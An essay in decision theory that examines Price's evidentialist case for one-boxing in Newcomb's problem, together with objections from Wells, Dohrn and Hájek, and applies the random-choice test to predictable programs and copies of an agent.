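The hardliner sees in a trustworthy crystal ball that a fair coin will land Tails and still accepts an even bet on Heads. Price thinks two-boxers make the same mistake. But the hardliner ignores news about what will happen whichever way they bet, while a two-boxer ignores only news that their own act would bring, which CDT was designed to exclude. So Lewis could consistently reject the hardliner's bet and take both boxes.

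### The dilemma for causalists

Price and Liu make a related argument that does not depend on chance. They take an example from a 1954 paper by Michael Dummett, who imagines finding that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. After months of this, he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to go on saying "Click!" so that nobody would have sent a bill. Price and Liu turn this into a Newcomb problem by charging him tuppence each time he says it. The envelope already contains a bill or it does not, so he would save tuppence either way by keeping quiet.

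In 1954 Dummett called the connection "quasi-causation", because he thought causes start processes that lead to later effects. By 1964 he was willing to call it backward causation. CDT recommends saving the tuppence on the earlier usage and paying it on the later one, so a causalist has to say which usage is right.

If defenders of CDT appeal to a rule that doesn't mention rational choice, such as that causes never come later than their effects, then they, like Hume and Russell, must explain why a rational agent should respect the rule. If they instead count as causes whatever it is rational to act on, CDT can't settle whether Dummett should pay, because one would have to know whether paying is rational before knowing what causes what. Price and Liu compare this to an equation with too many variables. They think the same difficulty arises for judgements about what would have happened otherwise.

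They turn the dilemma into a strategy for an imagined evidentialist called Devi. Whenever causalists propose a Newcomb problem, Devi asks who would end up richer. If the causalists can show, without relying on disputed causal claims, that one-boxers would not, Devi accepts their explanation and two-boxes. If the causalists admit that one-boxers would be richer, Devi suggests that the choice causes the prediction. It doesn't help causalists to stipulate that causation works normally, because Devi will ask why causation in that sense should still guide choice.

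This is a serious challenge, but causalists have some room to reply whether or not they accept that causation depends on rationality. Price concedes in a footnote that an account of causation need only explain its connection with rational action in normal cases. Objectivists can probably do that, since acting on ordinary causes normally works, and strange cases then remain open for everyone. If causation does depend on rationality, Price and Liu say that the only available account of rationality is "presumably" the evidentialist's. A causalist might start instead from the principle that one should prefer an act that is better however the past has gone. This supports two-boxing without mentioning causes. But it doesn't cover a coin that someone will toss at midnight, so anyone who wants to take both boxes in that case needs a broader principle.

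### Labels, regrets and riches

Price expects readers on both sides to suspect a verbal trick, and to object that calling the prediction an effect of the choice cannot make an irrational choice rational. He replies that one-boxing is rational however people decide to use the word "cause". This answers the objection, but it also means that the definition of "cause" cannot support one-boxing. The support has to come from the claim that choice should follow evidence when evidence and causal beliefs recommend different choices, which evidentialists already believed. Price adds an explanation of why causal beliefs usually guide us well, and a demand that causalists justify following them when one-boxers would end up richer.

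That last point is the taunt Lewis discussed, "Why ain't you rich?" The causal decision theorist James Joyce answers that a one-boxer who finds the million must believe it would have been there anyway, so by leaving the other box she "made an irrational choice that cost her $1,000".

Most evidentialists accept that a one-boxer would have had more money if she had taken both boxes, but deny that this matters. Price's EviCausalist denies that the one-boxer would have had more. If her choice influences the prediction, she would have found the opaque box empty had she taken both, and left with only $1,000. Joyce's complaint also has no force in the simple coin game, where someone who wins by betting on Tails would have won nothing by betting on Heads.

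So Joyce's argument and Price's reply each depend on a view of causation that the other philosopher rejects. In *Richness and rationality*, Bales (2018) agrees with Lewis that the argument from riches leads to deadlock. Price thinks the deadlock is worse for two-boxers because they bear the burden of explanation.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, argues that who ends up richer is a fair test of rationality only when everyone has an equal opportunity to get rich. Suppose an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to one-box and others to two-box, one-boxers will be much richer, but only because of their eyes. Blue-eyed people would get even more by taking both boxes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar if the predictor scans brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have.

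Price's paper gives a good answer to this. In the strong Newcomb problem, people would get rich even if a random device made them one-box, so no earlier property of their brains can explain their success. Where the predictor relies on such a property and cannot foresee random choices, Price too recommends two-boxing.

Wells has a harder case, in which evidentialists end up poorer. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. After the toss, a 99% reliable predictor foresees whether the agent will pay for the box. The predictor turns a light on if the box holds the check and the agent will take it for free, and off if it holds the invoice and the agent will pay. In the other two cases, a second coin toss decides whether the light is on. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or spend $2,000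 to choose without looking.

| What the agent knows | Expected value of paying for the box | Expected value of taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light is on | $2,900 | $2,700 |
| Light is off | −$3,700 | −$3,900 |
| Has not looked | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT, paying looks better once the agent looks at the light, whether it is on or off, but worse beforehand, because people who pay find it off about three-quarters of the time. Evidentialists who foresee that they would pay after looking spend $2,000 to avoid looking, take the box for free, and lose $1,000 on average. Causalists take the box for free whatever they see, and gain $1,000 on average. An evidentialist could avoid the loss by committing to take the free box, but Wells replies that causalists do better without having to commit.

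Price's answer about brain properties does not help here, since the first coin gives everyone the same chance of a check. EviCausalism also has the odd consequence, on a straightforward reading of Price's definition, that the agent gains influence over the contents of the box just by looking at a light. Before the agent looks, paying is no evidence about the contents, so they do not depend on it. Once the agent sees that the light is on, paying becomes evidence of a check. This would remain true even if the agent chose at random, provided the predictor could foresee the choice.

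## Which correlations a deciding agent may ignore, and what follows for predictable agents

Price's case for one-boxing depends on the claim that a correlation between act and outcome should count as evidence for a deciding agent only if it would persist if the agent chose at random. Price also needs a restriction like this because, without it, EDT seems to give foolish advice in ordinary medical cases.

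### The smoking gene

Suppose a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smokers then get cancer more often than other people, so smoking is bad news about one's health. EDT appears to advise someone who enjoys smoking to give it up, although giving it up cannot remove the gene. Lewis compared this advice to an ostrich's "useless policy of managing the news".

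Causalists can cite Cartwright's (1979) argument that only causal laws separate effective strategies from ineffective ones. On this view, giving up smoking fails as a strategy because of the causal facts, and laws of association do not reveal that it fails because they state only which things occur together. Price and Liu reply that if causes are to explain why some strategies work, there must be a way to tell which ones work without mentioning causes. Evidentialists can then use that method too. In this case, they can observe that people who quit to lower their probability of cancer have the gene just as often as people who keep smoking.

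Price's 1991 example is Coco, a chocolate lover who gets migraines. A bodily state causes people to eat chocolate and later causes a migraine. In *Egan and Agents*, Dohrn assigns a value of −100 to a migraine and 1 to eating chocolate. The state always leads to a migraine, and its probability is 90% if Coco eats chocolate and 20% if he abstains.

Eat: (−100 × 0.9) + 1 = −89

Abstain: −100 × 0.2 = −20

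Price has argued since *Against Causal Decision Theory* (1986) that Coco may not use the 20% figure. It comes from everyone who goes without chocolate, including people who never wanted any, whereas Coco would be abstaining for the unusual reason of avoiding evidence that he is in the state. Price appeals to the principle of total evidence, under which people should judge a probability using all the relevant evidence they have. Coco therefore needs to know how common the state is among people who abstain for his reason, and he has no idea. As Dohrn reports the argument, Coco should then ignore the correlation, as he ignores everything else he cannot estimate, and eat the chocolate because he will enjoy it.

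A closely related argument is the tickle defence. If a gene affects a rational person's choice, it must do so through their beliefs and desires, so a smoker can notice the urge to smoke (the "tickle") before choosing. Once they know about the urge, the choice gives them no further evidence about the gene. Brian Skyrms thought that this defence could be pushed "very far, but not, I think, far enough". Lewis accepted it for fully rational agents, but thought that decision theory should also advise people who do not know their own minds. Price replies, using a distinction from Horwich, that an act can be correct given someone's beliefs even if those beliefs are irrational. A smoker who overlooks their own motives has made a mistake about evidence, which is not a fault in EDT.

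Price's position changed less between 1986 and 2012 than it may appear. Wells lists the 1986 paper among attempts to reconcile EDT with two-boxing, and in 2012 Price defends one-boxing, but he still recommends the equivalent of two-boxing in medical cases, and two-boxing itself against realistic predictors. He also cites his 1991 and 1993 papers for the view that where evidence really does favour one-boxing, causal reasoning favours it too.

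### A different diagnosis

Dohrn thinks Price rejects too much of the evidence. If Coco eats the chocolate, he is probably in the state, and this probability is not hard to estimate. Only the probability that he is in the state if he abstains is unknown.

Dohrn argues that EDT goes wrong when it compares the two options. Coco knows that his choice doesn't affect whether he is in the state, yet the calculation treats the state as much likelier if he eats than if he abstains. This makes abstaining look too good if he is in the state, and eating look too bad if he is not. Dohrn proposes that in such cases an agent should use a fictional probability that is the same for every option, such as the average of the two figures, 55%. Eating is then worth −54 and abstaining −55, so Coco eats.

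Dohrn wants this remedy to cover a problem that Andy Egan devised in 2007. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Most people think he should not press it. According to CDT he should, because he is fairly sure that he is not a psychopath and pressing cannot turn him into one. Dohrn argues that Price's reply about Coco also implies that Paul should press, since it implies that he should ignore the correlation between pressing and being a psychopath. The random-choice test seems to lead to the same result, because if Paul pressed on the toss of a coin, his pressing would not be evidence about his character. Price brings EDT into line with CDT in medical cases, but in doing so he also inherits CDT's difficulty with Egan's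 problem.

To apply Dohrn's remedy, an agent must already know what does not depend causally on the choice. Dohrn applies it to Newcomb's original problem on the ground that the money is already either in place or not, but Price disputes the inference from this to the money's causal independence of the choice.

### Why one's own choice is special

By 2012 Price had come to think that the tickle defence, which has to find an inner sign of the gene in each case, puts the emphasis in the wrong place. Price looks for a more general argument in Ramsey's remark that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". In *The Direction of Causation* (1992), Price took this to mean that people treat their actions as statistically independent of everything except what they come to call the effects of those actions. A smoker who thinks this way will not treat smoking as a sign of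 the gene. Christopher Hitchcock has suggested that this independence may be a fiction that people need to see themselves as free, but Price would like to find a reason for treating actions this way.

Dummett's 1964 paper on bringing about the past suggests that someone can coherently believe an act will affect a past event only if they cannot find out beforehand whether the event happened. Suppose that saying "Click!" before opening an envelope seems to ensure that it contains no bill. If Dummett could first hold the envelope up to the light and saw a bill, he could say the word anyway and break the supposed connection, which philosophers call bilking.

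Price extends the point from past effects of an act to past causes of it. If an agent knew of some earlier state supposedly correlated with one choice, they could make the other. Price concludes that a deliberating agent cannot regard their choice as correlated with anything they might in principle know before making up their mind. A smoker could take a genetic test and then defy the result, so they should ignore the correlation between their choice and the gene.

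Bilking does not give this argument enough support. Even if I could defy a test result after seeing it, my choice may still be evidence when I have not seen it. A 90% correlation also allows some defiance. And the argument threatens one-boxing, because people can usually find out whether an opaque box contains money, for instance with an X-ray. Price has to suppose that in the strong Newcomb problem the contents are unknowable in principle until the agent has chosen. A correlation with something unknowable in this way does survive deliberation, and Price's EviCausalist counts it as causal.

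The argument draws on the idea that agents have a special authority about what they will do. Ismael compares this to making a promise, where the speaker needs no evidence of having promised because saying "I promise" makes it true. Some philosophers conclude that people cannot assign a probability to an act while deciding whether to perform it. Wlodek Rabinowicz summed up their view as "deliberation crowds out prediction", but opposed it. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi says that Rabinowicz found the case for this thesis uncompelling and thought it would matter less to the theory of choice than some of its supporters claimed. Levi defends the thesis on both points.

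In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek names Price among the thesis's defenders and argues against all of them. He objects that a person's credence about an act would have to vanish when they began deliberating and reappear when they finished, although credences should change only in response to evidence. Other credences would vanish too. Suppose Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. While choosing, he could have no credence about whether she will worry. It also seems odd that onlookers are allowed to estimate what he will do but he is not, since he knows more about his own intentions than they do.

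In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply that such gaps are common. An airport arrivals board shows no time while its flaps are turning. Similarly, if Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, and is now pacing the garden thinking over new evidence, it would be misleading to report that she is still 75% confident.

Liu and Price answer the last objection by drawing on Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. People who wonder whether they believe a claim normally consider whether it is true, rather than examining their own minds as a psychologist would. Similarly, people usually find out what they are going to do by considering what to do, so agents do have a special source of knowledge about their actions, namely deciding. Liu and Price imagine a guest whose landlady asks whether they will have toast today, and also whether they expect to order it. For a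 guest who is still deciding, the second question just repeats the first.

The remaining, modest thesis is that people cannot settle what to do while treating their own choice as just another event to predict. They can still remember an earlier estimate of what they would choose, or carry a phone that predicts them. Liu and Price accept that the thesis fails if someone counts the person and phone together as one agent. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, they say much of the dispute is about terminology. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova credits Hájek with exposing some bad arguments for the thesis, but objects that he never considers its most plausible version.

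The modest thesis seems right to me in outline, but it is not enough for Price's purposes.

EDT requires the smoker to estimate the probability of having the gene given that they smoke, which they can do without predicting whether they will smoke. To set the conditional probability aside, Price still needs Ramsey's stronger claim that actions are independent of everything except their effects.

### Two predictors

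Price's random-choice test puts that claim into practice. He imagines a device that assigns people at random to one option or the other, and requires an agent's own conditional probabilities to match those that would hold under random assignment. People assigned to smoke would have the gene no more often than people assigned not to, so the smoker can ignore the gene when deciding.

In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on how the predictor works. One kind of predictor foresees even random choices. Another extrapolates from people's characters, so it does no better than chance when a coin makes the choice. The figures below assume that this second kind fills the box for half of the people in the random game.

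| | Foresees random choices | Extrapolates from character |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for ordinary choices | 99% | 99% |
| Accuracy for random choices | 99% | 50% |
| Value of one-boxing | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Value of two-boxing | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Price's recommendation | One-box | Two-box |

The 50% is only an illustration, since two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at any other figure too, as it is under CDT. Price thinks any predictor even loosely modelled on real ones would fail to predict random choices, so his defence of one-boxing applies only to very unrealistic predictors.

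Price calls random experiments the best guide available, but not a foolproof one. A hidden common cause might influence both the randomising device and the outcome, or the device might disturb the outcome. In Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor penalises people who choose at random, so using a coin would change what the experiment is meant to measure.

Habitual one-boxers also still become rich against the predictor who reads character, while people who take Price's advice usually get $1,000. Price has to say, as causalists do, that the predictor rewarded the one-boxers for their characters and not their choices. Devi, the imagined evidentialist in the paper by Price and Liu, would probably one-box against this predictor. Devi gives up on the smoking case only because a person's reason for quitting breaks the link with the gene. But a good judge of character would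 foresee Devi's reasons too, so the link between choice and prediction would remain. Price's 2012 test and Devi's strategy therefore seem to conflict, although Price doesn't mention this in either paper.

### Programs and copies

Some agents are easier to predict than people. The AI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use the term "embedded agency" for agents being part of the world they reason about, which means others can inspect, predict or copy them. In *The Practical Arrow*, Price (2024) quotes Ismael's similar view that accounts of time should recognise that "we are a part of the universe" and that gathering knowledge is an activity within it. Price's 2012 paper does not discuss programs or copies, so the following applications are inferences from his account.

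Suppose a predictor reads a program's code, works out what it will choose, and fills the opaque box accordingly. There are two ways to randomise the choice. A coin could override the program's output after the predictor has read the code. The predictor could not foresee the coin's result, so by the random-choice test the program should two-box. Alternatively, a coin could determine beforehand whether the machine runs one-boxing or two-boxing code. The predictor would then read the selected code, so the choice would still be correlated with the box's contents, and the program should one-box.

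Price usually describes the test as having a device choose the act, which fits the first method. At one point, though, he describes it as randomizing "which decision policy an agent follows", which fits the second. Which method is used doesn't matter if the predictor is a seer, who would be right in both cases, but it determines the answer if the predictor reads code.

A program can be predictable to others and still be unable to use a prediction about itself. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) compares self-prediction with the halting problem. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because one could write a second program that obtains the first one's prediction about it and then does the opposite. Similarly, if a program always does the opposite of the prediction it is given, no prediction given to it will be correct. But another machine can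 still predict what the program will do, as long as the program isn't given the prediction. So a choice can be open from the program's standpoint, as Price's account requires, even though someone else already knows the result.

A harder case involves two copies of a program in separate rooms with identical information. Each may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves its $1,000. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, which Lewis argued is a Newcomb problem. The values of the two options depend on whether the test uses a separate fair coin for each copy or one coin for both.

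| | Separate coins | One coin for both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |

With separate coins, each copy does better by taking the money. With a shared coin, each does far better by leaving it.

Price argues that a correlation that survives deliberation must also survive random choice, because deciding to follow a random device is a special case of deliberating. This inference fails for copies of an agent. If two copies each decide to follow their own coin, the coins may land differently, even though the copies would have agreed on any choice they reached by reasoning alone.

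The bilking argument seems to favour leaving the money. If one copy learned the other's choice in advance, it would have information that the other lacked, and we would no longer have reason to expect them to agree. So neither copy can learn the other's choice and then exploit the correlation, which makes the correlation look like the kind that Price counts as causal. But separate coins favour taking the money. Price's account does not settle which answer is right, because it does not specify whether a copy is choosing what one machine does or what the program does wherever it runs.

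### Free will and transparent boxes

Price admits that his account requires agents to see their actions as "uncaused", at least while they are deliberating. He calls EviCausalism "a rope that binds causation to the fate of free will". If free will turned out to be an illusion, causation might be one too, which would be a problem for the many people who doubt free will but believe that some events cause others. Liu and Price's later work partly addresses this problem, since people can find out what they will do by deciding, even if their decisions have causes.

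Price's extreme example is a Newcomb problem in which both boxes are transparent. If the agent can see the $1,000,000 and is free to take both boxes, it is hard to see how they can still believe that taking both is correlated with an empty box. If they cannot break that correlation, they seem to have no choice. For an EviCausalist, this is the same puzzle as a supposed case of causation in which the agent knows the effect in advance. Price concedes that reducing the two puzzles to one does not eliminate the puzzle.

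Wells describes a milder version, in which the agent may look inside the opaque box or pay to choose without looking. As in the case with the light, evidentialists would pay not to look, because they would take both boxes whatever they saw. With a 90% reliable predictor, their expected payoff is $101,000 if they look and $900,000 if they take one box without looking, so they would pay up to $799,000 not to look.

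The transparent case involves no contradiction for a program. A predictor could run the code on an image of a full box, and fill the real box only if the program would leave the $1,000. A program that sees the $1,000,000 would then leave the $1,000, and the predictor would have known this before the program started. Whether such a program still has a choice is part of the free will question that Price leaves open.
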